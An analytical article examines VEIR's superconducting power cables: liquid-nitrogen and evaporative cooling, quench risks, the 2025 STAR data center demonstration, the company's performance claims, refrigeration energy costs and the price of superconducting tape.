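Almost all superconducting cables that utilities have connected to their grids use a closed loop of liquid nitrogen. Herzog and Kutz, of the gas company Messer, describe one version. A pump sends nitrogen into the cryostat at −206 °C (67 K). The nitrogen warms slightly as it absorbs heat along the cable, then flows back through a return line. A heat exchanger cools it before it recirculates.

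The nitrogen has to stay liquid because gas bubbles cool the tapes poorly and can weaken the electrical insulation. Operators prevent boiling by keeping the nitrogen cold and under pressure. At 20 times atmospheric pressure, it doesn't boil until about 115 K.

Because it doesn't boil, the nitrogen can absorb heat only by getting warmer. Its temperature rises by

ΔT = q × L / (m × C)

where q is the heat entering each metre, L is the length, m is the mass of nitrogen flowing per second and C is its specific heat, about 2,000 joules per kilogram per kelvin. Ashworth, Moriconi and Heidel (2022), in *Systems and Methods for Cooling of Superconducting Power Transmission Lines*, a VEIR patent, give an example with 5 watts of heat per metre and a flow of 1 kilogram per second. The nitrogen warms by 1 degree every 400 metres. If it enters at 68 K and must stay below 75 K, it needs cooling again after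 2.8 kilometres.

A line hundreds of kilometres long therefore needs a cooling station every few kilometres, each with machinery, a power supply and backup equipment. Ashworth and colleagues argue that this has been a major obstacle to using superconductors on the grid.

This is hardly a problem in a data center, because the nitrogen in a 300-metre cable would warm by only 0.75 degrees with the same flow and heat leak. Cables shorter than 5 kilometres need only one cooling station, at one end, according to the Uptime Institute (2025).

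### VEIR's evaporative method

VEIR's method grew out of work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Steve Ashworth, later a co-founder of VEIR, and David Reagor looked for a way to cool long cables with fewer refrigeration stations. Their 2011 paper, *A novel cooling scheme for superconducting power cables*, proposed spraying nitrogen onto the superconductor through small holes in a pressurized pipe, so that some of the nitrogen evaporated. The laboratory's project ended, and the idea was largely forgotten until Heidel and his colleagues at Breakthrough Energy Ventures found it in 2019, according to MIT News.

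Evaporation is effective because turning a liquid into a gas takes a lot of heat. A kilogram of liquid nitrogen absorbs 204 kilojoules when it evaporates, but only 14 when it warms by the 7 degrees in the patent's example. Conant and colleagues say evaporation provides 20 times the cooling, which is correct compared with letting the nitrogen warm by 5 degrees. Compared with 7 degrees, it provides about 15 times as much.

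The design in the patent moves the boiling away from the superconductor. Nitrogen enters the cable under pressure at about 77 K and warms to about 79 K over a section of 200 metres to 1 kilometre. At the end of the section, a small part of the nitrogen passes through a narrow opening into a vessel open to the atmosphere. The pressure drops, so this nitrogen boils and settles at 77.4 K. The rest, still liquid and under pressure, flows through a heat exchanger in the vessel and gives up heat to the boiling nitrogen. It then continues along the cable at close to 77 K.

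The share of the nitrogen that has to boil off at each vessel is

f = ΔT × C / γ

where γ is the heat of evaporation. For 2 degrees of cooling, that is 2 × 2 ÷ 204, or about 2 percent. The vessel needs no refrigerator and can work without an outside power supply. On VEIR's overhead lines, Conant's 2022 slides of the same title show an evaporator on a pole about every kilometre and a nitrogen supply station about every 100 kilometres. In 2022, ARPA-E's *High Current 10 kV Direct Current Superconducting Transmission Lines and Grid Architecture*, a record from the US government's energy research agency, described a project to combine new conductors and better insulation with VEIR's "existing distributed, evaporative cooling architecture".

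One drawback of this method is that the nitrogen escapes, so the operator has to replace it. At a heat load of 5 watts per metre, each kilometre of cable boils off about 2.1 tonnes a day. The operator doesn't run a refrigerator on site, but liquefying the replacement nitrogen still takes electricity.

The other drawback is that the cable needs more tape. A vessel open to the atmosphere can't cool the nitrogen below 77.4 K, so the superconductor runs warmer than in a conventional loop. In the 3-megawatt example, a cable that reaches 79 K needs 47 tapes per pole, almost 40 percent more than one that stays below 75 K.

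Some closed loops also use evaporation. They pump gas away from a bath of liquid nitrogen to lower its pressure, which makes the bath boil at a lower temperature and chill the nitrogen in the loop. VEIR's patent instead describes boiling the nitrogen at atmospheric pressure, in simple vessels spread along the line.

### Does VEIR's data center cable use evaporation?

It's unclear whether VEIR's data center cables are cooled by evaporation. When VEIR announced its data center demonstration in November 2025, it mentioned only "a novel cooling system". Gizmodo's *Microsoft-Backed Startup Hits a Milestone in the Race to Power AI* described evaporation, comparing it with sweat cooling the body, but drew on an interview Heidel had given ten months earlier. VEIR was still promoting its grid lines then, so he may have been describing those.

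A data center has less reason than a transmission line to use evaporating nitrogen for cooling. Its cables are short enough for one cooling station, and it has electricity to run a refrigerator. Evaporation would also require regular nitrogen deliveries or a nitrogen plant on site, and pipes to carry the gas safely outdoors. But a tank of liquid nitrogen can keep cooling a cable during a power failure. VEIR could use a closed loop in normal operation and keep evaporation as a backup, but its patents for transmission lines aren't evidence that it does.

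### What happens in a quench

A quench is the sudden loss of superconductivity in part of a conductor. It can start where a tape has a defect, where the nitrogen stops flowing properly, or where the current briefly exceeds the limit. The 40-tape pole described above has a critical current of 4,800 amperes at 77 K, but only 3,750 at 79.8 K. At full load, less than 3 degrees of warming would eliminate its margin.

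Beyond that point, the voltage along the tape rises steeply. At 20 percent above its critical current, the pole would produce about 55 watts of heat per metre. If the nitrogen can't remove this heat quickly enough, the tape warms, which lowers its critical current and produces more heat, so the warming accelerates.

As the REBCO film becomes resistive, the current moves into the copper on the tape's surfaces. With 20 micrometres of copper on each face, 40 tapes have a total copper cross-section of 6.4 square millimetres, far too little to carry 3,750 amperes for long. Even at 77 K, where copper has about an eighth of its room-temperature resistance, the current would produce about 4,400 watts of heat per metre. If none of that heat escaped, the tapes would initially warm at about 150 degrees per second. The nitrogen around the tapes slows the warming, as does a copper core, which many designers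 include to share the current in an emergency.

The damage depends on how much of the cable quenches at once. A short circuit can push the current above the limit along the cable's whole length, which spreads the heat over many metres. The added resistance also helps limit the fault current, which Shields and colleagues count as an advantage.

A quench that starts at a single weak point is more dangerous. In HTS tapes, the resistive zone typically grows by only millimetres or centimetres per second, so the heat stays concentrated in a small area. The voltage across that area is also small at first, which makes the quench hard for protection equipment to detect. If the equipment cuts the current early enough, the nitrogen cools the tapes and they recover. Otherwise, the heat can permanently damage the film or melt the tape.

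## What has VEIR built and tested?

VEIR has publicly described three test systems: an indoor power line in 2022, a 30-metre outdoor line in 2023 and a data center cable in 2025. The first two were prototypes for the electricity grid. Only the data center cable resembles the product VEIR now wants to sell.

### The overhead lines

VEIR now says it was founded in 2019, although its 2023 announcement gave the year as 2020. In March 2021, VEIR presented a design for high-voltage superconducting transmission lines. Utilities had put earlier superconducting cables underground, and the cables' refrigeration equipment was too heavy and bulky for overhead use. VEIR's evaporative cooling needs no refrigerators along the route, so the company planned to hang its lines from poles like ordinary power lines.

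The indoor line carried 4,000 amperes, which VEIR called a first for an overhead superconducting line. Ordinary lines carry much less. Shields and colleagues cite a 115,000-volt line that delivers 180 megawatts, which works out to about 900 amperes in each conductor.

By July 2023, VEIR had built and energized the outdoor line in Woburn, which was 100 feet (30 metres) long and hung from standard utility poles. Shields and colleagues give its capacity as 4,000 amperes and mention two evaporative cooling units. The line had a single conductor, whereas a three-phase line needs three. VEIR described the demonstration as "low voltage" but did not specify the voltage.

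According to MIT News, VEIR's first product was to carry up to 400 megawatts at up to 69,000 volts. That takes about 3,350 amperes in each conductor, so the prototype could already carry enough current. But the test used a low voltage and delivered very little power, because a short superconducting line needs only a small voltage to drive a large current around a test circuit. At 50 volts, for example, 4,000 amperes would amount to only 0.2 megawatts. VEIR had shown that it could keep a conductor cold outdoors at a useful current, but not that the line's insulation could withstand 69,000 volts or that the cooling would work over many kilometres.

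National Grid's collaboration with VEIR included a British study with the University of Strathclyde on superconducting overhead lines. The Energy Networks Association, the trade body for Britain's network companies, published a summary that put the technology at readiness level 4 out of 9, meaning that it works in a laboratory. The partners planned to find out whether suitable equipment existed for lines of 3,000 to 5,000 amperes, then test prototypes at live sites in later phases.

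The study finished its first phase, "Discovery", according to National Grid's *HTS Alpha phase* (2025). This August presentation listed the study among projects the company had "historically" supported. It also set out basic questions about superconducting circuits in general, including their lifetime cost and the tests needed to justify installing one. Three months later, VEIR's announcement of its data center demonstration mentioned National Grid only as an investor.

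### Why VEIR turned to data centers

VEIR's shift from utilities to data centers took about two years. In 2023, the company was working toward an overhead AC line that would meet utility standards. In 2024, MIT News listed data center operators among the interested customers, but the product was still a transmission line. The headline of VEIR's January 2025 funding announcement put "AI Data Centers" ahead of "High-Capacity Power Lines".

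Heidel's case for data centers is mainly about speed. He told POWER in February 2026 that the gap between how fast data centers are built and how fast the grid is upgraded had become "a central planning and economic challenge". He had earlier told MIT News that a high-power transmission project can take a decade or more, and that developers had abandoned quite a few because of local opposition or complexity. A startup that depends on such projects could run out of money before completing its first sale.

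The new market also suited the technology VEIR already had. A data center feeder carries a large current at low voltage over a short distance, much like the line VEIR had built in Woburn. At 800 volts DC, the 4,000 amperes of the earlier lines would deliver 3.2 megawatts, which is close to the "more than 3 MW per cable" VEIR later quoted for its data center system. VEIR hasn't said whether the data center cable uses the same conductor design as the earlier lines, but the similar capacity suggests that it didn't have to start from scratch.

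In the same interview with POWER, Heidel still listed utilities among VEIR's customers, alongside data center operators, designers and equipment manufacturers. For data centers, he described links between substations and the buildings they supply, as well as smaller distribution equipment that operators could add in phases as a site grows.

### The STAR demonstration

In November 2025, VEIR announced that it had delivered 3 megawatts through a single low-voltage cable in a simulated data center near its headquarters. Three megawatts is enough for 13 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks at their maximum design power. VEIR calls the system STAR (Superconducting Technology for AI Racks) and says it is designed for up to 800 volts.

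This was a large step beyond the 2023 line. If VEIR's description is accurate, the cable carried a high current at a useful voltage and delivered the power to a load. However, VEIR has published few of the details an engineer would need to judge the test.

| Detail | What VEIR has published | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage and current | A design limit of 800 volts, but no test values | The lower the voltage, the more current the cable had to carry |
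| AC or DC | Nothing | Alternating current heats the superconductor |
| Cable length | Nothing | A longer cable lets in more heat and is more likely to contain a weak spot |
| Duration | Nothing | A short test can't show that the cooling keeps up |
| Type of load | "Simulated" data center | Real AI racks change their power draw sharply |
| Cooling power | Nothing | Buyers need it to work out whether the cable saves energy |
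| Fault tests | Nothing | A short circuit or a loss of cooling can damage the tapes |
| Outside verification | Nothing | All the results come from VEIR |

The length of a test is especially important because a cable that starts cold can stay cold for a while even with a weak cooling system. Suppose a 100-metre cable held 100 kilograms of pressurized liquid nitrogen. Using the typical figures given earlier, about 2 watts per metre would leak in along the cryostat and 170 watts through each of four current leads, for a total of 880 watts. Even with the cooling switched off, that would warm the nitrogen by only about 1 degree every four minutes. A ten-minute test could therefore succeed without showing that the cooling system works. A run of several days at full load would be much stronger evidence, because the temperatures would have time to settle.

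VEIR probably didn't use working AI racks as the load. At the prices implied by Tom's Hardware's sales estimate, 13 Vera Rubin racks would cost at least $65 million, more than half of what VEIR had raised by then. Engineers usually test power equipment with load banks, sets of resistors that turn electricity into heat. Load banks can test whether a cable carries its rated current, but they normally draw steady power, so they wouldn't show how the cable and its controls respond to the swings of an AI load.

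VEIR's announcement quotes Peter Gross, a data center specialist, who called the demonstration successful and said the technology was ready for today's designs. The announcement doesn't say whether he examined the measurements or has a financial interest in VEIR, so his praise isn't independent verification.

VEIR may have good reasons to withhold technical details from competitors, and it can show potential customers more under a confidentiality agreement. But a single demonstration can't support some of its conclusions. The company says the test confirmed STAR's safety, resilience and reliability "across a range of data center environments", but it describes only one environment, which was simulated. Reliability also takes a long time to establish, because rare failures may not appear until a system has run for months or years.

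### What did VEIR compare its cable with?

VEIR claims that STAR can deliver up to 10 times the power of conventional cables, cover more than 5 times the distance and fit into a route more than 20 times smaller. Jendrischik attributed these figures to the company. VEIR doesn't specify the size, metal or operating temperature of the "conventional options" and "traditional cables" it compares STAR with. The claims are plausible against some copper cables but wrong against others.

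**Ten times the power** at the same voltage means ten times the current. The US electrical code rates a common large copper cable (253 square millimetres in cross-section) at 380 amperes. STAR would carry 3,750 amperes, about ten times as much, if it delivered its 3 megawatts at 800 volts DC. A DC circuit also needs a return conductor, so a superconducting cable containing both poles would replace about 20 of these copper cables.

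STAR looks much less favorable when compared with a busway. Manufacturers sell busways rated at 5,000 amperes, while STAR would carry 3,750. A busway is heavier than a cable and loses voltage over distance, but VEIR can't claim that STAR carries ten times as much power as a busway.

The tenfold figure also predates STAR. In 2022, EE Power's *U.K.-based National Grid, VEIR to test superconductor power lines* reported that VEIR claimed its grid technology could carry up to ten times the current of conventional wire. The figure therefore seems to be a general comparison between superconductors and ordinary metal, and the demonstration may not have measured it.

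How far STAR must run to meet VEIR's claim of five times the distance of copper depends on how much voltage the copper is allowed to lose. With the loading and 1 percent loss used earlier, an 800-volt copper feeder can run about 110 metres, so STAR would have to run 550 metres. A superconducting DC cable could certainly go that far if the cooling kept up. With a 3 percent loss, the copper could run 330 metres, and STAR would have to run 1,650 metres. VEIR hasn't reported testing a cable of either length, so unless it ran a test it hasn't reported, the claim is a calculation.

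VEIR says the route is 20 times smaller, but not whether it means width or cross-section. If it means width, the reduction depends heavily on distance, because a longer copper route needs more cables. The table below assumes copper cables of 500 square millimetres, each about 35 millimetres across, in a single layer with gaps of the same width. They deliver 3 megawatts at 800 volts DC with a 1 percent loss.

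| Length of route | Copper cables needed | Width of copper route | Widest superconducting cable that would be 20 times narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 14 | About 1 m | About 50 mm |
| 500 m | 34 | About 2.4 m | About 120 mm |

A cable 50 millimetres across would be very slim for two poles, flowing nitrogen and a vacuum jacket. A 120-millimetre cable is easier to believe, although Vision Electric's 800-volt design is 200 millimetres across. VEIR's claim is therefore more plausible for long routes than for short ones. Stacking the copper cables in several layers would narrow their route and weaken the claim, but the cables would run hotter. The "routing footprint" also excludes the cooling equipment and terminations, which take up space elsewhere.

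VEIR also says STAR supports "reduced latency", meaning shorter delays when computers exchange data. A power cable could do this only indirectly, perhaps by helping operators put racks closer together. Light takes about 5 billionths of a second to travel through a metre of optical fiber, so moving two racks 10 metres closer would save only about 50 billionths of a second each way.

TechRadar's *Microsoft bets on high-temperature superconductors to cool data centers* stated that copper or aluminum carrying 3 megawatts would give off roughly 150 to 200 kilowatts of heat, but it gave no voltage or distance. At 800 volts DC and the copper loading used earlier, a feeder gives off about 270 watts per metre, so it would need to be 550 to 740 metres long to produce that much heat. A 100-metre feeder would produce about 27 kilowatts. The article's figure is possible for a long route across a campus,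 but far too high for a typical feeder inside a building.

### From 3 megawatts to "hundreds of megawatts"

VEIR says the demonstration "proved" that its technology can scale to deliver hundreds of megawatts in and around a building. The test delivered 3 megawatts, so this is an extrapolation by a factor of about 100. Data Centre Magazine's *Superconducting Cables* presented it as a test result, stating that the demonstration shows the cable can safely deliver hundreds of megawatts.

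An operator could reach that scale in two ways. One is to install 100 STAR cables, which would carry 300 megawatts at 3 megawatts per cable. Each would need terminations and a supply of liquid nitrogen. A test of one cable is useful evidence for this approach, but it doesn't show how a large network of cables would share cooling equipment or respond when part of that equipment fails.

The other way is to raise the voltage. A three-phase circuit carrying 3,750 amperes per conductor at 33,000 volts delivers about 214 megawatts. This is closer to how engineers would normally carry so much power, and the current is no higher than in an 800-volt STAR cable. But the insulation would have to withstand about 40 times STAR's maximum voltage while very cold, and the conductors would have to handle the heat from alternating current. The 2023 line and STAR both ran at low voltage, so neither tested the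 insulation.

Other companies have operated superconducting cables at medium and high voltage, so carrying hundreds of megawatts is physically realistic. VEIR would still need to test its own cable at those voltages.

### Microsoft's evaluation

Microsoft, a potential customer, has seen at least some of VEIR's work in person. A photograph in a February 2026 Microsoft post shows Judy Priest, chief technical officer of its Cloud Operations and Innovation group, with VEIR's chief technology officer, Erhan Karaca. The caption places them at the "factory test of 3MW superconducting cable". It doesn't specify whether this was the STAR demonstration or a separate test, or whether Microsoft's engineers took any measurements.

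In the same post, Microsoft wrote that superconductors had "already demonstrated the potential" to make the cables that deliver power directly to a rack about ten times smaller. It didn't identify the test or say whether it meant diameter, cross-section or weight. Microsoft also said that improvements in cost and manufacturing had only recently made the technology viable at the scale of its cloud.

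Microsoft was more cautious when The Register, a technology news site, asked about its plans. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Microsoft said superconductors remained "in the development and evaluation stage for adoption at Microsoft's scale". The company was testing the technology with partners and trying to work out where it could be useful. TechRadar noted that Microsoft had given no date for using it.

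These statements are compatible if Microsoft thinks the technology could become affordable but doesn't yet trust it in a working data center. They are hard to reconcile with VEIR's claim three months earlier that its technology was "ready to deploy". Heidel told POWER that month that VEIR's goal was to create "a credible pathway from demonstration to deployment". That pathway included manufacturable cable designs, a prepared supply chain and compliance with safety standards, all of which customers normally expect from a supplier before they install its product.

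### How has the timetable held up?

VEIR has met some of its technical goals, but its commercial plans have slipped. In 2024, MIT News reported that the company aimed to complete its first commercial-scale, high-power pilot in 2026. VEIR was developing overhead lines at the time and has not announced such a pilot.

According to Data Center Dynamics, VEIR planned in January 2025 to prove its concept that year by installing its technology at a data center. It held the STAR demonstration that November, but in a simulated data center near its headquarters. A real site would also have tested installation by outside contractors, compliance with local building rules and the response to a changing load.

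VEIR then expected to name its first adopters within months and to reach full commercialization in 2026. Dina reported in October 2026 that VEIR was still moving from testing to its first commercial projects, and Market Business News described the new funding as a way to prepare for commercial deployments. VEIR still had not named a customer. The description of Heidel's interview with Pierpoint, published on November 18, does not mention a pilot, and VEIR had not publicly announced one by early December.

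An undated VEIR job advertisement, *Solutions Engineer*, describes work that remained when the company posted it. The engineer would spend the first six months developing reference designs. By the end of the first year, the engineer would help certify VEIR's systems for data centers, write installation guides and user manuals, and design "early pilot implementations". If VEIR filled the job after the demonstration, these tasks could easily extend into 2027.

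Such delays are common for new electrical equipment, and VEIR could be running a confidential pilot. On the public record, though, its data center technology is a working prototype. A prototype demonstrated in a simulated setting usually counts as level 6 on the readiness scale that the Energy Networks Association used. To reach level 7, VEIR would have to run a prototype in an operating data center.

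## Does the cable save energy once its cooling is counted?

The refrigeration that keeps a superconducting tape cold uses electricity continuously, so the "lossless" advantage Microsoft describes applies only to a steady current in the cold tape itself. Janakiraman argues in *The What, Where, and Why of High-Temperature Superconducting Feeders in Data Centers* that a fair comparison has to include the heat that leaks into the cryostat, the refrigeration plant's electricity and, in AC cables, losses in the conductor and its insulation.

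At 800 volts and full load, a 200-metre superconducting feeder still uses less energy than ordinary copper. But the saving is less than 2 percent of the power delivered, and it shrinks quickly if the load is lower or the copper is thicker.

### The heat budget

Heat enters a superconducting DC cable along its length, through the cryostat, and at its ends, through the current leads in the terminations. The total is

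Q = q × L + N × c × I

where Q is the heat in watts, q is the heat leak per metre of cable, L is the length, N is the number of leads (four for a cable with two poles), c is the heat each lead lets in per thousand amperes and I is the current in thousands of amperes.

The leads matter most in a short cable carrying a large current. *Current Lead Optimization for Cryogenic Operation at Intermediate Temperatures* (Bromberg, Michael and colleagues, 2009) studied superconducting distribution for data centers at about 400 volts and 20,000 amperes, and found that the leads were the main source of heat.

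Designers can't reduce c much in a simple lead. Shabagin (2022), in *Development of a CMRC cooled 10 kA current lead for HTS applications*, derives the minimum from the rule that a metal's thermal conductivity multiplied by its electrical resistivity is roughly a constant times the temperature:

c = 1,000 × √(L₀ × (T₁² − T₂²))

where L₀ is the constant (2.44 × 10⁻⁸ volts squared per kelvin squared), T₁ is room temperature and T₂ is the temperature at the cold end. Between 300 K and 77 K, this gives the 45 watts per thousand amperes mentioned earlier. *Current Leads, Links and Buses* (2015) also notes that the minimum is almost the same for every metal. Copper departs slightly from the rule, and its actual minimum is about 42 watts.

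### The cooling penalty

A refrigerator has to pump this heat from the cold cable up to room temperature. The cooling penalty is the electricity it needs, in watts, to remove one watt of heat. Thermodynamics sets a lower limit, named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot:

K(min) = (T₁ − T₂) / T₂

At 65 K, a typical temperature for a closed nitrogen loop, the Carnot limit is (300 − 65) ÷ 65 = 3.6 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed. Real refrigerators need several times more because of friction, pressure losses and imperfect heat exchangers. One that reaches 25 percent of the Carnot efficiency needs 3.6 ÷ 0.25, or about 14.5 watts per watt of heat. At 77 K, it would need 11.6 watts if it reached the same percentage.

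The electricity needed for cooling equals the penalty times the heat, K × Q. Each watt of heat that enters the cable at 65 kelvin therefore requires about as much electricity as 14 or 15 watts of heat in a copper conductor.

### A 75-megawatt example

*Solving Data Center Power Bottlenecks* compares copper and superconductors for delivering 75 megawatts at 800 volts over 200 metres to a block of computers. Aether Transmission Systems, which prepared the paper in 2026, is developing superconducting feeders and has forecast its revenue from installing them, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison uses the performance Aether expects from its own design and is best treated as an illustration.

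| | Copper | Superconductor |
|---|---|---|
| Conductor temperature | 50 °C | −208 °C (65 K) |
| Heat produced in the conductor or entering the cold parts | 1,500 kW | 17 kW |
| Electricity for refrigeration | None | 244 kW |
| Total power used | 1,500 kW | 244 kW |

The copper figure is easy to check. At 800 volts, carrying 75 megawatts takes a current of 93,750 amperes. Aether gives the copper's resistance as 0.000171 ohms, so the power lost as heat is 93,750² × 0.000171 watts, or about 1,500 kilowatts.

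The superconductor figure takes more work. Aether's appendix lists a heat leak of 0.3 watts per metre, 45 watts per thousand amperes for each of four leads, and 0.07 watts of heat removed per watt of electricity, which is a cooling penalty of 14.3. It then gives 5.69 kilowatts of heat and 81.3 kilowatts of electricity for one 200-metre feeder. These numbers fit a feeder carrying 25 megawatts, or 31,250 amperes:

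Q = 0.3 × 200 + 4 × 45 × 31.25 = 60 + 5,625 = 5,685 watts

Three such feeders carry 75 megawatts and need 3 × 81.3 = 243.9 kilowatts, the figure in the paper. Aether doesn't mention splitting the load among three feeders, but the calculation matches the figure only with that split. The split makes little difference, because a single feeder would need about 242 kilowatts.

The leads let in 99 percent of the heat, so Aether's figure for them matters far more than its figure for the leak per metre. At 45 watts, the lead figure leaves almost no allowance for joints or imperfect construction. The leak of 0.3 watts per metre is optimistic, since Judge reports about 2 watts per metre for well-insulated busbars, but using the higher value adds only 15 kilowatts.

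Aether also leaves out some energy on both sides. The leads have electrical resistance and draw about 17 kilowatts from the feeder, and pumps need power to circulate the nitrogen. If the copper route runs indoors, the building's cooling system has to remove 1,500 kilowatts of heat. If it uses 1 watt for every 10 watts it removes, that adds 150 kilowatts. These omissions probably make copper look slightly better than it is.

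### What would a 3-megawatt cable need?

VEIR has not published how much electricity its cooling uses. Nexithon Technologies' *VEIR raised $110M to replace copper inside AI data centres* (2026) calls this the "deciding line item". An estimate for a cable of the size VEIR demonstrated therefore has to use Aether's assumptions.

At 3,750 amperes and over 200 metres, the heat is

Q = 0.3 × 200 + 4 × 45 × 3.75 = 60 + 675 = 735 watts

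With a penalty of 14.3, cooling takes about 10.5 kilowatts. Copper loaded as in Aether's example gives off 300 watts per metre, or 60 kilowatts over the route. (The earlier figure of 270 watts per metre was for copper at 20 °C, while Aether's copper runs at 50 °C.) Compared with copper, the superconducting cable saves about 49 kilowatts, or 1.6 percent of the power it delivers.

On a short route, the leads cancel the saving. They need about 9.6 kilowatts of refrigeration however long the cable is, while copper's losses grow with every metre. The two are equal when

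300 × L = 9,640 + 4.3 × L

which gives a length of about 33 metres. The break-even length is almost the same for the 75-megawatt block, because the heat from the leads and the heat from copper at a fixed loading both rise in proportion to the current. A superconducting feeder that only crosses a room would waste energy at any size.

### How sturdy is the saving?

All these results depend on full load, thin copper and an efficient refrigerator. The table shows results for the 200-metre, 3-megawatt route with each of four assumptions changed separately, then with all four changed together.

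| Case | Loss in copper | Electricity for cooling | Saving | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aether's assumptions | 60 kW | 10.5 kW | 49 kW | 33 m |
| Heat leak of 2 W per metre | 60 kW | 15 kW | 45 kW | 36 m |
| Twice as much copper | 30 kW | 10.5 kW | 19 kW | 66 m |
| Small refrigerator, penalty of 32 | 60 kW | 24 kW | 36 kW | 74 m |
| Half load | 15 kW | 8 kW | 7 kW | 100 m |
| All four changes | 7.5 kW | 29 kW | −21 kW | None |

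Running at partial load reduces the cable's energy savings the most. Copper's losses fall with the square of the current, so at half load they drop by three quarters. The heat entering the superconducting cable falls much less, because its leads still conduct heat from the room. Bromberg and colleagues calculated that a copper lead lets in 42 watts per thousand amperes of its rating at full current and 27 watts with no current. In the half-load row, the difference between these values is assumed to vary with the square of the current. With the computers switched off, the 3-megawatt cable would still need about 7 kilowatts for cooling.

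Half load is also closer to normal operation. Operators often supply important equipment through two feeders, each able to carry the full load if the other fails, so neither normally carries more than half. Two superconducting feeders sharing 3 megawatts would save about 14 kilowatts compared with two copper ones, or 0.5 percent of the power.

The refrigerator's efficiency is the least certain input for a small system. Aether's assumptions imply about 640 watts of electricity per thousand amperes for each lead. Bromberg and colleagues assumed that refrigerators reach only 11 percent of the Carnot efficiency, which they called relatively conservative, and got 1,360 watts. Shabagin puts the total for a simple lead cooled by a single cryocooler (a compact refrigerator for very low temperatures) at about 1,200 watts. Small refrigerators tend to be less efficient than large ones, and 735 watts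 of heat requires only a small one. VEIR could get closer to Aether's figure by cooling several cables with one large refrigeration plant.

Better leads would also help. Cooling a lead partway along, at about 145 K, removes some of the heat at a temperature where refrigeration takes less electricity. Bromberg and colleagues calculated that this would cut electricity use by a third, and that another cooling stage would save only about 6 percent more. A second approach uses Peltier elements, semiconductors that move heat when current passes through them. Shabagin cites a 500-metre cable project in which leads with these elements let in 30 watts of heat per thousand amperes. He calculated that his own design, which passes a refrigerant through channels inside the lead, would need about 490 watts of electricity per thousand amperes in total, but he had not yet tested it.

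The estimates above are for direct current, which VEIR's demonstration also used, according to Aether. In a 200-metre AC cable, each additional watt of loss per metre would add almost 3 kilowatts to the power needed for refrigeration.

### Refrigeration or delivered nitrogen?

An operator can also buy liquid nitrogen and let it boil away. Judge reports that Vision Electric would rather have nitrogen delivered occasionally by truck than produce it on site. According to Shabagin, AmpaCity, a 1-kilometre superconducting grid cable in the German city of Essen, uses an open liquid nitrogen system to cool its terminations.

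With 204 kilojoules absorbed per kilogram and 86,400 seconds in a day, the daily consumption is

m = Q × 86,400 / 204,000

in kilograms, with Q in watts. The table applies this to the cables above at full load, assuming that a road tanker delivers 20 tonnes and ignoring losses during storage.

| Cable, 200 m long | Heat | Nitrogen boiled off per day | One tanker lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW, leak of 0.3 W per metre | 735 W | 310 kg | About 9 weeks |
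| 3 MW, leak of 2 W per metre | 1,075 W | 455 kg | About 6 weeks |
| 75 MW, leak of 0.3 W per metre | 17,055 W | 7.2 tonnes | Just under 3 days |

"Occasional" deliveries are therefore realistic for one 3-megawatt cable but not for a large campus. At the same rate per megawatt, a 300-megawatt campus would need more than one tanker a day, so most operators would probably prefer a refrigerator.

Buying nitrogen moves most of the electricity use to the gas company's plant. Large plants typically use around 0.5 kilowatt-hours to produce a kilogram of liquid nitrogen, so producing 310 kilograms a day takes a constant 6.5 kilowatts. That is less than the 10.5 kilowatts for on-site refrigeration, partly because large plants are more efficient and partly because nitrogen boiling at atmospheric pressure cools the cable only to 77 K. A refrigerator working at 77 K with 25 percent of the Carnot efficiency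 would need 8.5 kilowatts. The data center's meter would record almost none of the electricity used to make the nitrogen, so a comparison based only on the data center's consumption would make the cable look more efficient than it is.

After the liquid boils, the cold gas can flow up along the leads and absorb some of their heat before escaping. Shabagin calculates that such a lead consumes 0.444 kilograms of liquid per hour for every thousand amperes. At that rate, the four leads of a 3-megawatt cable would use about 160 kilograms a day, compared with 286 if the gas didn't cool them.

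### How much of the data center's power is at stake?

In Aether's example, the cable saves 1,256 kilowatts, or 1.7 percent of the 75 megawatts delivered. At constant full load, that is about 11 million kilowatt-hours a year. The saving would be worthwhile for an operator with a fixed grid connection, who could use the power to run a few more racks. But the copper in the example loses 2 percent of the power. If an operator limited that loss to 1 percent, the superconductor would save only about 0.7 percent.

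Changing how the building converts power could save more. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates a gain of up to 5 percent from converting grid power directly to 800 volts DC at the data center's entrance, because this eliminates conversion stages. Suppliers often group this gain with the benefits of superconductors, but an operator can get much of it with copper. A superconducting cable is needed for this gain only where the distance would make an 800-volt copper feeder impractical.

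Raising the voltage also removes most of the loss that a superconductor could avoid. At 13,800 volts AC and the same loading, copper carrying 3 megawatts over 200 metres would lose about 3 kilowatts, less than the 800-volt superconducting cable needs for cooling. For high-voltage lines, the Uptime Institute finds that losses in conventional cables are usually about equal to the energy needed to run the cryogenics.

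The saving would be much larger if a conventional 3-megawatt link gave off 150 to 200 kilowatts of heat, a figure that TechRadar's *Microsoft has some bright ideas for keeping future data centers cool* repeats. That much heat implies a route of several hundred metres, and even over that distance a superconducting cable would need only about 12 kilowatts for cooling. But the copper would lose 40 to 53 volts out of 800. Few designers would accept such a large drop, and thicker copper or a higher voltage would eliminate much of the loss.

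## What would it cost, and is there enough superconducting tape?

VEIR has not published a price for its system. An outside estimate has to start with the superconducting tape, because its market price is roughly known, and then add the cost of the cryostat, terminations, cooling plant and installation.

### The price of the tape

Manufacturers and analysts compare superconductors by price per kiloampere-metre (kA-m), which is the price of one metre of conductor that can carry 1,000 amperes. A tape that carries 120 amperes at 77 K and sells for $18 per metre costs $150 per kA-m (18 ÷ 0.12).

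Uptime Institute's *Superconductivity for power delivery* (2025) put the price at about $150 per kA-m in August 2025 and said most analyses expect superconductors to start replacing high-voltage cables commercially once the price falls below $50. Uptime describes the $150 as a price for cable, but it matches the price of tape alone. *Commercial compact fusion triggered REBCO tape industry* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported $15 to $30 per metre, which is about $115 to $250 per kA-m if that refers to tape 4 millimetres wide that carries 120 to 130 amperes at 77 K.

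Few tape prices from 2026 are public. The best clue comes from a report that Tokamak Energy, a British fusion company, wrote for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. *The Quality Control Landscape for HTS Tape* (2026) estimates that a planned British fusion plant needs tens of thousands of kilometres of tape, worth hundreds of millions of pounds at today's prices. That suggests roughly £10 per metre, but the estimate is too rough to show whether tape has become cheaper since 2025.

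Uptime says prices have been falling by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, tape would cost about $130 per kA-m now and reach $50 around 2036. Faraday Factory Japan (2024), a large tape maker, told a conference that its price halves with every tenfold increase in volume. If so, a fall from $150 to $50 would require almost 40 times the volume.

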